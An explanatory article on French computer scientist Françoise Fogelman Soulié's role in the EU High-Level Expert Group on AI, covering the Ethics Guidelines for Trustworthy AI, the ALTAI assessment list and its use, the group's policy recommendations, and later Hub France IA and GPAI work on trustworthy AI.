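# Françoise Fogelman Soulié and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

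## The expert group and Fogelman Soulié's place in it

Françoise Fogelman Soulié is a French computer scientist who sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a body of 52 people that advised the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, from June 2018 to July 2020. The group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, as well as policy recommendations and a checklist called ALTAI that organisations can use to examine their own AI systems. The group had no power to make law, but the Commission calls its work central to the development of the Commission's approach to AI. The 52 members shared authorship, so it is hard to say what any one of them contributed.

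Fogelman Soulié, whose name also appears as Soulié-Fogelman and Françoise Soulié, has worked since the 1980s on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. She trained at the École normale supérieure and took her doctorate at Grenoble in 1985, with a thesis on the theory of computation in networks. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Françoise Fogelman-Soulié* lists twelve doctoral students, among them Léon Bottou, later a prominent machine-learning researcher; the OECD's biographical page, *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, reports that she supervised 20 theses. She was a professor at Paris XI University in Orsay, where, according to a speaker's biography, *Françoise Fogelman Soulié*, she directed the first French research team on neural networks. She then went into business, where she co-founded Mimetics, which sold software for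 reading printed characters, started a data-mining group at the services company Atos Origin, ran a customer-data agency at Business & Decision, and helped manage the data-mining company KXEN until the German software firm SAP bought it. She later worked on TeraLab, a project of the Institut Mines-Télécom, and headed a data science team at Tianjin University in China. She co-founded Hub France IA, an association of French companies, public bodies and researchers created in 2017, and is its scientific adviser.

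### Why the Commission wanted an expert group

In April 2018 the Commission published a strategy for AI at the invitation of the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. The strategy had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and Germany had already begun work on their own ethical rules, as had Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai, and private initiatives were producing more. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this variety helped debate but left businesses in the single European market unsure which rules to follow. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the expert group at the Commission. She wrote in her own name, but she was an insider and defends the group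 against its critics, so her judgements call for some caution. Her account of dates and procedure is detailed and usually referenced.

The Commission began recruiting experts before it had published the strategy. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* dates the call for applications to 9 March 2018 and the deadline to 9 April. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* opens with the gains AI might bring to health, farming, public administration and transport, and the business opportunities for European industry and small firms. When it opened the call, the European Commission (2018) said the experts would advise it on building a "European AI Alliance", support the coming strategy, and draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year. The Alliance became an open online forum where anyone could register and comment on the group's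 work.

The mandate centred on two documents. The Guidelines were for practitioners, meaning people and organisations, other than consumers, that develop, deploy or use AI systems. The policy and investment recommendations (the Recommendations) were for European institutions and national governments, and covered competitiveness as well as regulation.

The Commission wanted the expert group to work out what ethical principles require in practice, such as what a developer has to do to respect human autonomy, rather than write another list of principles. An advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had already issued a statement on AI, which its representative presented at the expert group's first meeting. Smuha argues that the practical questions called for a large and mixed group, because philosophers could not answer them without engineers and lawyers, and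 academics could not answer them without the companies that build the systems and the organisations that speak for workers and consumers.

### Fifty-two members and two working groups

The European Commission named the members on 14 June 2018 and described them in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) as representatives of academia, business and civil society. They came from 28 countries, by Smuha's count, and 44 per cent were women. Slides from March 2019 on the European Parliament's website list 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Companies had the largest share but not a majority, and critics later disputed this balance.

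Fogelman Soulié does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. She appears in the list of members as a consultant in data mining and artificial intelligence. By 2018 she had been a professor, founded and managed companies, and co-founded an association whose members include firms and researchers. The slides give totals without names, so they do not show which total includes her.

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman and former president of Nokia, chaired the expert group. Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, chaired the working group that drafted the Guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, chaired the one that drafted the Recommendations.

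### From the first draft to ALTAI

The group first met on 27 June 2018 according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), or on 28 June according to Smuha. It published a draft of the Guidelines on 18 December and opened it to public consultation for six weeks, receiving more than 500 comments. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019.

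The group then worked quickly for a body of that size. According to the timetable in the Parliament's slides, it would agree in principle on the first two chapters on 14 February and on the third at a second meeting later that month, then finish the text on two days in March. The group had by then met nine times in person. It published the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019, and the Commission adopted a formal statement of policy welcoming them the same day. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and that their reports rarely receive such a statement.

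The Guidelines included a first version of the assessment list, which the group had doubts about. Members had wanted to try the questions on real cases before publishing them, but the nine-month deadline left no time, so they proposed a pilot phase. It began on 26 June 2019, the day the group published its 33 Recommendations, and ran until 1 December. Organisations could answer an online survey, take part in long interviews or comment through the Alliance. The Commission meanwhile extended the group's mandate by a year.

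More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020. The group's mandate ended that month, when it also released a fourth, much less well-known document, which considers how the Recommendations might apply to the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and connected devices.

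### What the group meant by AI, and by "trustworthy"

The group wrote a separate paper to give itself a common definition of AI. The European Commission's *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the paper as expanding the definition in the Commission's own strategy, with enough detail to be useful in discussions of ethics and policy while remaining readable for non-experts. The strategy had defined AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, to reach particular goals. The group added the steps between analysis and action. It defined an AI system as software, possibly joined to hardware, that people design and give a complex goal. The system gathers data about its environment, interprets the data, reasons about what it has found, and decides on the best action towards the goal.

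This broad definition covers both systems that follow symbolic rules written by people and systems that learn a numerical model from data, such as the neural networks on which Fogelman Soulié built her career. The group added that AI, as a field of science, includes machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics.

"Trustworthy AI" is the group's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws and regulations. Ethical AI adheres to ethical principles and values, including where the law is silent or out of date. AI must also be robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. For example, a recruitment tool might break no law, and its makers might want to treat applicants fairly, but if it goes wrong whenever a CV has an unfamiliar layout, it is not robust and therefore not trustworthy in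 the group's sense.

The group held that each condition is necessary but not sufficient alone. It also acknowledged that the three may conflict in practice, and said that society should then try to realign them, which is more an aspiration than a method. The Guidelines' seven requirements, which range from human oversight to accountability, are more detailed and are meant to give practitioners guidance they can apply.

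The December 2018 draft had only two conditions. One was technical robustness, and the other combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles. Many commenters objected that this blurred the line between law and ethics, and some suspected that a company might present voluntary good behaviour as a substitute for legal duties. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and "lawful" and "ethical" became separate conditions. The final version also states that the Guidelines are not meant to replace or deter present or future regulation.

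Another objection was that trust holds between people, so a machine cannot deserve it. Here the group broadened the term to cover the system in its setting, including the people and organisations that build, deploy and use it, throughout its life cycle. This makes the term easier to defend but harder to check, since testing the software alone could not establish that an AI system is trustworthy.

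### What the record shows of her part

Fogelman Soulié was a member of the expert group. Her name is on the member list, and the OECD's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025) mentions her membership when it introduces her as co-chair of a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

There is also good evidence that she signed the Guidelines. Smuha reports that every member signed and that nobody used the right to dissent. The group's rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed, and they allowed any member to withhold a signature and write a dissenting opinion instead.

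Fogelman Soulié put her name to the framework as a whole in April 2019, so a single sentence from it cannot fairly be reported as her opinion. Smuha points to a note on the first page of the Guidelines, according to which members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the text. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had included a similar reservation, "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points".

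The other documents are also credited collectively. The European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes the Recommendations to the group. The online version of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) also attributes the checklist to the group, and its acknowledgements thank a funder, Science Foundation Ireland, but name no drafter. Smuha's remark about signatures applies only to the Guidelines.

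The slides from March 2019 name the chairs of the two working groups but no other members, so they do not show whether Fogelman Soulié belonged to either. Smuha describes the legal task force but does not say who sat on it. No passage in the Guidelines, the Recommendations or ALTAI can be traced to Fogelman Soulié.

There is no evidence that Fogelman Soulié worked on technical robustness or data quality, or that she sided with the companies when the group disagreed. There is also some reason not to infer this from her expertise in machine learning and long experience of industry. The group's most bitterly contested question was whether the Guidelines should list artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, among their concerns. Members argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption. Yet Smuha recalls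 that on this and the other most controversial points, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. Knowing that a member came from a company or a university was therefore often a poor guide to that member's position, and it is a worse guide to Fogelman Soulié's because she had spent decades in both.

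## What the group's three documents say and how they work

The Guidelines that Fogelman Soulié signed in April 2019 have three chapters. In the first, the group derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights. In the second it turns the principles into seven requirements, and in the third it breaks the requirements down into questions for the people who build or use a system. ALTAI is the revised version of that third chapter. The Recommendations instead deal with what governments should do.

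### From rights to principles

The group started from the rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. It chose those AI seemed most likely to affect: human dignity, individual freedom, equality and non-discrimination, democracy and the rule of law, and citizens' rights such as the right to vote. This gave 52 people with different outlooks a basis that the member states had already accepted. But lawyers wrote these rights mainly to restrain public authorities, and the rights offer engineers little direct help.

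Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI draws four principles from fundamental rights and turns them into seven requirements for AI systems. Respect for human autonomy means that a system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, with special attention to cases where one side has more power or information, such as an employer dealing with an employee. Fairness includes a fair spread of benefits and costs, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a particular result. Some models are so complex that even their makers cannot explain a given output, and for these the group accepted substitutes such as good records and outside audits.

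### What the seven requirements ask for

The requirement of human agency and oversight follows from the principle of autonomy. Users should understand a system well enough to make their own decisions, and somebody should supervise it. The group described three arrangements for supervision. With a human "in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. With a human "on the loop", a person can intervene during design and monitors the system as it runs. With a human "in command", a person oversees the system's wider effects and decides when to use it, if at all. The group did not insist on a human in the loop for every system. Many systems, such as spam filters, would be useless if a person had to approve each decision.

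Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and results that others can reproduce. One ALTAI question is whether the developer has had people attack the system to find its weaknesses. This requirement has more questions than any other. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) took this as a sign of how urgent the group considered the risks.

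Under privacy and data governance, developers have to maintain the quality of their data, control who sees it, and consider the privacy effects of non-personal data. Transparency means being able to trace which data led to a decision, explaining the decision to users, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

The requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness covers access as well as bias in data and design. For example, someone who relies on a screen reader should be able to use the system. The group also advised developers to consult the people a system affects, and to keep consulting them after launch.

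Societal and environmental well-being covers energy use, democracy and work. Employers should inform and consult workers and their unions before they introduce a system, and should ask whether it will cause workers to lose skills. Users raised the concern about skills at a Whirlpool factory that tested a voice assistant to guide operators through complex tasks. According to *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, the users valued the assistant but warned that operators who always followed its suggestions might become passive, leaving the factory with no real experts who could work without it.

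Accountability, the last requirement, means that outsiders can audit the system, workers and others can report problems safely, and people who are harmed can get redress.

### When the requirements conflict

Developers cannot always satisfy all seven requirements at once. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give the example of audit logs, which make it easier to hold an organisation to account but create privacy risks. The group treated the requirements as equally important, so developers cannot settle such a conflict by checking which one ranks higher.

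The group set out a procedure for handling tensions between interests and values. The developer identifies the interests and values at stake, openly acknowledges any trade-off between them, and weighs it by the risk to safety and to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. The developer then gives reasons for the decision, documents it and keeps it under review. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that the final Guidelines discuss these tensions more fully than the draft did. Two conscientious teams could still follow the procedure exactly and reach opposite decisions, but each would leave a record that others can examine.

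### How the pilot turned the 2019 list into ALTAI

Early reactions to the Guidelines were favourable. *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019), the European Commission's statement welcoming them, reports that stakeholders liked their practical nature. The pilot was a harder test because organisations had to answer the questions.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence sorted the criticisms under four headings: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and good practice. In response, it shortened the list, removed duplicates and made the wording consistent. It added jumps that let an organisation skip questions made irrelevant by an earlier answer. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations. Without that separation, a company might treat a legal duty as optional advice.

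The group also aimed to use fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. It succeeded only in part, since one question in the final list is still whether the organisation provided "appropriate training". *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which applies ALTAI to hospital tools, counts 63 questions in the list, or more than a hundred with all the sub-questions. It also warns that a plain yes or no is not enough, and that some questions require deep knowledge of fundamental rights or cybersecurity.

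Barry O'Sullivan, who had chaired the working group on the Recommendations, built the online version of ALTAI with his team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. The expert group's instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, advise an organisation to bring together developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the front-line employees who will work with the system. Questions on a white background are about the system's features, and answers to blue questions are used to produce recommendations. In the red passages, the organisation rates its own compliance.

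At the end, the user receives a list of recommendations and a spider-web diagram with one axis for each requirement. The results are confidential, and the group states that good scores do not guarantee that a system meets the requirements. Radclyffe and his co-authors found that users cannot see how much each answer counts towards the scores, or what the tool does with free-text answers. A high score therefore reflects the organisation's own assessment of its system, and outsiders have little to check it against.

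### A worked example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It buys a system that scores each CV and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 80 and rejects the rest unread.

Before using ALTAI, the company should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a separate check of whether the system might infringe people's rights. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* suggests questions for this assessment, beginning with discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. A company that has deleted dates of birth from the CVs, for example, may overlook that the system can still see the year each applicant left school, which indicates their age.

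On oversight, ALTAI asks whether the organisation has "a 'Stop' button or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". The company can truthfully answer yes, since the recruiter can switch off the ranking and read the CVs in the order they arrived. But with 1,000 CVs to read, she is unlikely to do so. She can also reorder the top 80 as she pleases, but no human has considered the other 920 applicants. The assessor has to decide whether that is acceptable.

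One of the questions on bias is whether the organisation has considered how diverse and representative the people in its data are. To answer it, the company has to look at the past hiring records the system learned from, and it may find that most of the people in them were men. A later question is "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?"

Suppose the system shortlists 60 of the 120 qualified men and 20 of the 40 qualified women, and nobody else. By one common definition this is fair, because the system has found half of the qualified applicants in each group, but by another it is unfair, because the system has shortlisted 10 per cent of all the men and only 5 per cent of all the women. Adjusting the software cannot settle which definition the company ought to use. ALTAI makes the choice explicit, and another of its questions prompts the company to consult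 the people affected, but the company still has to choose. If it decides who counts as "qualified" from ratings by past managers who undervalued women, the first definition will hide the bias.

ALTAI's question on redress is whether "redress by design mechanisms" are in place, meaning that the developer has planned from the outset how to detect and correct wrong decisions. ALTAI sets no minimum for these mechanisms, so an e-mail address for complaints might be enough for a yes, though it would be of little use to an applicant who never learns that software ranked her. A yes would be more convincing if the company told applicants about the ranking, gave reasons on request, and had a second person reread a disputed CV without seeing its score.

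The company in the example also faces a conflict between fairness and privacy, of the kind the Guidelines describe. To test the ranking for ethnic bias, it needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which it otherwise has good reason not to collect. It would have to weigh the two principles and record the reasons for its decision.

### ALTAI in use

Most evidence on ALTAI comes from teams that applied it to their own systems, so their satisfaction with the results is weak evidence. The changes they made afterwards are more informative.

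*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Its lowest ALTAI scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. To address human agency and oversight, the team added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy. For societal and environmental well-being, it argued for regular assessment of the environmental impact and a smaller footprint. It decided that the other five requirements called for no changes. The assessment drew attention to a weak spot in oversight, but a disclaimer does not in itself give a dentist or a court any new way to check or overrule an estimate.

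*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is similarly lenient. It presents an interface that showed medical specialists the system's prediction for an X-ray image together with an explanation, and asked them how far they trusted the two combined. The paper judges the interface "fully consistent" with ALTAI's requirement of human agency and oversight because it clearly told users that an AI model and an explanation method were at work. That is closer to transparency than to oversight, because a doctor can know that a machine made a prediction and still be in no position to challenge it. The specialists' trust was fairly low, which the paper takes as proof that its framework can expose a system's limitations, but the specialists' ratings revealed those limitations, not the paper's answer to ALTAI.

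*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports a more favourable assessment from SHAPES, a European project on technology for healthy ageing. The project's partners found the tool reliable and easy to use in their pilots, and thought companies could use it to compare their results with other companies'. These comparisons would be hard to trust, because each company rates itself and nobody outside knows how the tool weighs the answers.

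In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI in three rounds to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system then in development. Two authors drafted the assessment, two others worked with them to refine it from an ethical perspective, and four more reviewed it from an industry perspective. All eight had inside knowledge of the project. They found most of the list applicable, but concluded that a supplier of one car component could not by itself answer the larger questions about society and the environment.

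Prégent and Grinbaum, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, watched other people use the requirements in a training course they built around ALTAI. They based its exercises on six use cases from AIOLIA, a European research project. In three-hour sessions, groups of up to seven people identify the ethical problems in a case, match them to the seven requirements and choose measures in response. Participants in the early pilots had difficulty matching problems to requirements, which may be due as much to the requirements as to the participants. Profiling workers' behaviour, for instance, can count as a problem of privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, and Prégent and Grinbaum accept that the answer depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. They also had to split the first requirement into oversight and autonomy before they could attach measures to it.

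They take seriously the objection that checklists encourage box-ticking, where people assume that a completed form makes a system ethical. Their remedy is to have people argue about the questions in groups and use the list only as a reminder of what they might overlook. This seems right, but it requires a trainer and willing participants, which a company filling in the form alone doesn't have.

Reviewers have found other gaps. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes criticism that ALTAI supplies no criterion for judging an answer and leaves that to businesses. *E-LENS* (2025), which draws on the review by Radclyffe and his co-authors, adds that ALTAI offers no guidance suited to an organisation's progress on AI ethics and lacks actionable recommendations. The tool does return recommendations, so the last objection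 can only be about their usefulness.

The most serious gap that Radclyffe and his co-authors identify is that ALTAI does not include a fundamental rights assessment. Private companies rarely carry one out, so a tool designed to help them might have been expected to include it. ALTAI only advises companies to do the assessment first, and a poor result, or a failure to do it at all, has no significant effect on the score. The company in the example could skip the question about discrimination and still get a favourable diagram.

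Specifying the evidence in advance can make the answers more demanding, and *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* does this for medicine. To show human oversight, for example, a developer would have to produce evidence such as controls for overruling the system, displays of how uncertain it is, and training materials for staff, which an auditor could ask to see.

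### The Recommendations

The group numbered its Recommendations from 1 to 33. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders helped write them, gives a figure of more than 100 in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. That figure makes sense if one counts the separate actions under each heading.

The first half of the document covers four areas where the group thought trustworthy AI could do the most good. Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists them as humans and society, the private sector, the public sector, and research and academia. The second half covers the data and infrastructure, skills, regulation and money Europe would need to achieve this. The document treats governments as holders of large amounts of data and as standard setters. The European Commission pointed out when it presented the document that they also buy AI systems.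 A public body can influence the market without any new law by refusing to buy untrustworthy software.

Much of the document is economic policy. The group wanted small firms to get the legal and technical help with applying the Guidelines that large companies can get from their own lawyers and engineers. It proposed changes to education from pre-school to university, retraining for workers, and efforts to bring more women into science and technology. It also called for lawful and ethical ways to share data, more research funding, a common European research roadmap, and measures to train researchers and keep them in Europe.

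The group was blunter here about harmful uses than it had been in the Guidelines. ALLAI's selection of the most striking proposals starts with a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, followed by calls to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance and to counter commercial surveillance. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts also opposed lethal weapons.

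The group favoured regulating AI according to risk, except for uses it wanted banned. The more likely and the more serious the harm, the stricter the rules should be, so a system that affects people's livelihoods would face many more obligations than one that recommends films. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* mentions a comprehensive mapping of the relevant European laws, which would show where existing rules on matters such as data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and liability already covered AI and where gaps might require new rules.

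The group also asked policymakers to consider compulsory assessments, including one of fundamental rights, for private-sector systems that could significantly affect people's lives. This could plausibly cover a system that ranks job applicants. If it did, the company with 1,000 applications would have to check for discrimination, which ALTAI only advises it to do.

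## How Fogelman Soulié has presented and applied the requirements

The fullest document to carry Fogelman Soulié's name since the expert group's mandate ended is *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance* ("First steps towards trustworthy AI"), a 50-page guide that the association Hub France IA produced with the consultancy Wavestone in 2025. She signed its one-page editorial as scientific adviser, together with Bertrand Cassar, the association's vice-president for trustworthy AI. In it, they argue for what organisations should do, but mention neither the expert group nor the seven requirements.

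### The case in the editorial

Fogelman Soulié and Cassar argue that complying with rules and standards is not enough to make AI trustworthy. An organisation also has to deal with technical matters such as security and robustness, address ethical questions, train its staff and be open about how it uses AI. This is close to the expert group's description of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, although they note only that the term has many definitions and do not choose one.

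Their most practical claim is that trust requires governance inside the organisation, which in the rest of the guide means people with a clear duty to oversee its AI. They want this from companies that use AI systems as well as those that supply them, and for minimal-risk systems as well as high-risk ones. This makes sense even for a spam filter, because a company without governance has nobody to decide that the system carries little risk.

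They also present trustworthy AI as a means of preserving strategic autonomy against the world's technological powers. They give no argument for this, and the link is weak. A French insurer can supervise an American model carefully and still depend on the American company that runs it. Governance might help a little, because a company that knows which systems it has bought, and on what terms, can change supplier more easily. *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, a 2026 Hub France IA white paper by Cronel, Epalle and colleagues, addresses this dependence directly, in hardware, infrastructure and software, and describes Europe as a legislator without an industry. Fogelman Soulié is not among the paper's named authors, reviewers or contributors, so its argument is not evidence of her views.

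### What the working group wrote

A group led by five people from Wavestone and Hub France IA wrote the body of the guide, with 13 contributors from organisations such as the railway company SNCF and the postal service La Poste. The credits list Fogelman Soulié and Cassar separately, under "validation". She presumably approved the text, but there is no sign that she drafted any of it.

The members agreed early on that people constantly invoke trustworthy AI without a clear consensus on what it covers. They looked at the voluntary risk framework used in the United States, China's state-controlled approach and international standards, and chose the expert group's framework as their base. They oversimplified it by writing that lawfulness, ethics and robustness reinforce one another and do not conflict, whereas the expert group had acknowledged that the three may conflict. The original would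 be more useful to a company whose test for bias conflicts with privacy law.

The working group also holds that organisations earn trust through a system's daily use and cannot impose it through board decisions or charters. To earn that trust, the system has to meet a need that its users recognise as real. Users also need suitable training and have to understand the system well enough to question and correct it.

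This is sensible advice on introducing software to employees, but it is less good as an account of trustworthiness. The expert group meant AI that deserves trust, while the working group describes how users come to trust it. A recruiter might find a CV-ranking system useful, clear and easy to learn even though it discriminates against women. The applicants never use the system, so they never get to decide whether to trust it.

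The working group recalls that Amazon built a CV-sorting tool in 2014 that discriminated against women applying for technical jobs, and abandoned it after its teams had spent three years failing to correct the problem. The group presents this mainly as a waste of time and money.

The group says that committees cannot decree trust, but it also proposes several committees. Specialists from the legal, security and technical departments would meet every two months, a project committee every month, and project teams twice a month. A council of senior executives would handle the hardest cases. A committee can control risks without creating trust, so the proposal doesn't quite contradict the group's view. But a company short of time could easily set up the committees without consulting the staff who use the systems.

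### From inventory to mitigation

The procedure in the Hub France IA guide starts earlier than ALTAI, which begins with a system that an organisation already knows it has. The guide's first step is an inventory, because many organisations do not know what AI they are using. Whoever compiles it has to question every department, not just the IT staff. The working group is particularly concerned about "shadow AI", which includes tools that employees use without permission and AI features that suppliers add to existing products without changing the contract. For each system, a register records where the data came from, what the system is for, whom it affects and how the law classifies it.

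The next step is screening with a short questionnaire, typically of 10 to 30 questions. These cover the system's classification under the AI Act (the EU's binding law on AI), its use of personal data, its exposure to cyberattack, and any other risk the organisation considers important, such as damage to its reputation. Screening is meant to save effort, because lawyers and security specialists cannot examine every system in depth. If the risks are high and the expected benefits fairly small, the group advises against starting the project.

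Systems that need a closer look go on to a full assessment. The data protection officer examines the effects on personal data, and security specialists examine possible attacks. The project team reviews the risks at each stage of the system's life, estimating how likely each one is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society. ALTAI is one of four resources suggested for this step, and another is an MIT catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. The organisation then ranks the risks, decides how to remove or reduce them, and sets up controls to check that the measures work.

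Teams repeat the assessment and mitigation at every stage, from the first idea to daily operation, but they screen only once, when they first identify the project or system. Suppose a personnel department registers a chatbot for drafting job advertisements, and the screening rates it as low-risk. A year later, a recruiter starts pasting in CVs and asking for the ten best candidates. Read literally, the procedure does not require anyone to screen the chatbot again, although it now affects people's livelihoods.

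### Does adaptation weaken the common standard?

The working group tells each organisation to begin by defining its own principles of trustworthy AI, because a company that buys finished software faces different problems from one that builds models, and because organisations differ in culture and in how they are run.

Buyers and developers must sometimes pursue the same requirement in different ways. A buyer usually cannot inspect the data a model learned from, so the group advises it to obtain independent evaluations and contract clauses on transparency.

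Problems arise when a company adapts the requirement itself. It must obey the law, and the group insists on respect for fundamental rights, but the company could leave environmental well-being out of its principles. Because the screening questions partly follow those principles, the omission could also remove the question that would have exposed the problem. The company could still call its AI trustworthy, and a customer comparing it with a competitor would not know that the two were using the word differently. The group does ask companies to document their decisions about AI and to be open about them with customers, suppliers and shareholders. This would be a better safeguard if companies also had to state which of the seven requirements they had dropped, and why.

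The association's own publications show how meanings can drift. Hub France IA's *L'IA Éthique en pratique* (2024) is the second edition of a practical guide by its ethics working group, which redefined the principles after going back to the work of the expert group and of Numeum, a French digital-industry association. There are still seven, and they correspond roughly to the originals:

| The expert group's requirement | The ethics guide's principle | What the principle covers |
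|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Three forms of human control; consent |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety | Robustness; reliable results; physical protection |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Anonymity; control over data and consent to its use |
| Transparency | Explicability | Transparency; justification; intelligibility |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Bias; diversity among designers; open access |
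| Societal and environmental well-being | Lasting impact | Environment; social and economic contribution; health |
| Accountability | Human responsibility | Accepting the consequences; control and auditing |

The new list has some advantages. Companies can count diversity among designers, and the second edition covers generative AI, which had spread widely since the first. But some familiar terms have new meanings. In the ethics guide, a human in the loop now intervenes at chosen stages rather than having a say in every decision, and a human on the loop only supervises. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report a human in the loop when one has a person check every rejected applicant and the other has a person look only at the final shortlist.

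The ethics working group warns readers not to treat its grid of recommendations as a checklist. It wants them to ask why they are building a system as well as how, and to give reasons when principles conflict. For instance, demanding very reliable results can make a model harder to explain and increase its environmental footprint.

Yet the same guide includes tables of good practices in which teams record whether each point concerns their project and whether they have taken it into account. The introduction calls these tables checklists and recommends them for quick validation. Under one entry, developers are to estimate, where possible, the percentage of a system's foreseeable uses that are beneficial or harmful, and to set a threshold. A system with nine trivial beneficial uses and one deadly use would score 90 per cent beneficial, because the percentage does not reflect how serious each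 use is.

The guide credits three coordinators, 16 contributors and two further experts. Cassar is one of the contributors, but Fogelman Soulié is not listed. The guide is therefore evidence only of how her association interprets the requirements.

### The paper on the draft AI Act

Fogelman Soulié is the first of four signatories to Hub France IA's *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023), which the association addressed to the EU institutions while they were still negotiating the AI Act. The paper sets out the shared position of a working group rather than her personal position. The signatories write that the compliance process for high-risk systems takes up the expert group's ethical principles "in part" and builds them into the design of a system, but they do not specify which part is missing.

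Much of the paper is about keeping the burden on companies manageable. The signatories welcomed penalties scaled to a firm's size and priority access for small firms to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. They doubted that the developers of general-purpose models, especially open-source models with many contributors, could foresee every use of their work. They approved of a duty to look for bias rather than to guarantee its absence.

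Two of their positions fit less well with the expert group's risk-based approach. They questioned whether AI that assesses people and sets prices for life and health insurance should count as high-risk, although an unfair decision can seriously harm the person insured or refused cover. They also welcomed an exemption for systems whose output is purely accessory to a decision. A company whose recruiter reads only the CVs that an AI system ranks highest would be tempted to claim this exemption because a human makes the final choice.

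### Small firms and the Global Partnership on AI

The 2025 guide is for large organisations, and its layers of meetings would overwhelm a firm of ten people. The working group left small and medium-sized firms for later. Fogelman Soulié had already worked on their problems for several years at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), where she co-chaired the working group on innovation and commercialisation.

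Her first co-chair was Jean-François Gagné, the founder of Element AI and another former member of the expert group. According to the OECD, their working group had 30 experts from 15 countries. Its task was to help turn research into products and get these into use, especially in small firms. GPAI's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* dates the group's first report to November 2020 and lists Laurence Liew of AI Singapore as her later co-chair.

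The GPAI working group was much more of an industry body than the EU expert group had been. In 2023, 18 of its 33 GPAI experts came from industry and only one from civil society (GPAI, 2025). It was therefore better placed to know what businesses needed than to hear from the people on whom businesses would use AI.

GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025), which dates from November 2021 but was posted later, gives three reasons why small firms hesitate to adopt AI. They have trouble finding suppliers they can trust, know too little about AI to see where they might use it, and lack guidance on an adoption strategy.

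The committee proposed an online portal that each member country could adapt for local use. Suppliers would submit their products, and the portal's administrator would approve them before they appeared and make sure they complied with established ethical principles. The committee gives GPAI's values and the OECD's AI principles as examples, but does not mention the seven requirements.

This approach is very different from ALTAI's. A small firm would not have to assess the product itself because somebody else would already have checked it, which is an advantage for a firm with no lawyer or data scientist. But a firm could still use an approved product unfairly. And if each country ran its own approvals, the same product might pass in one and fail in another. GPAI does not name Fogelman Soulié as an author of the committee's report.

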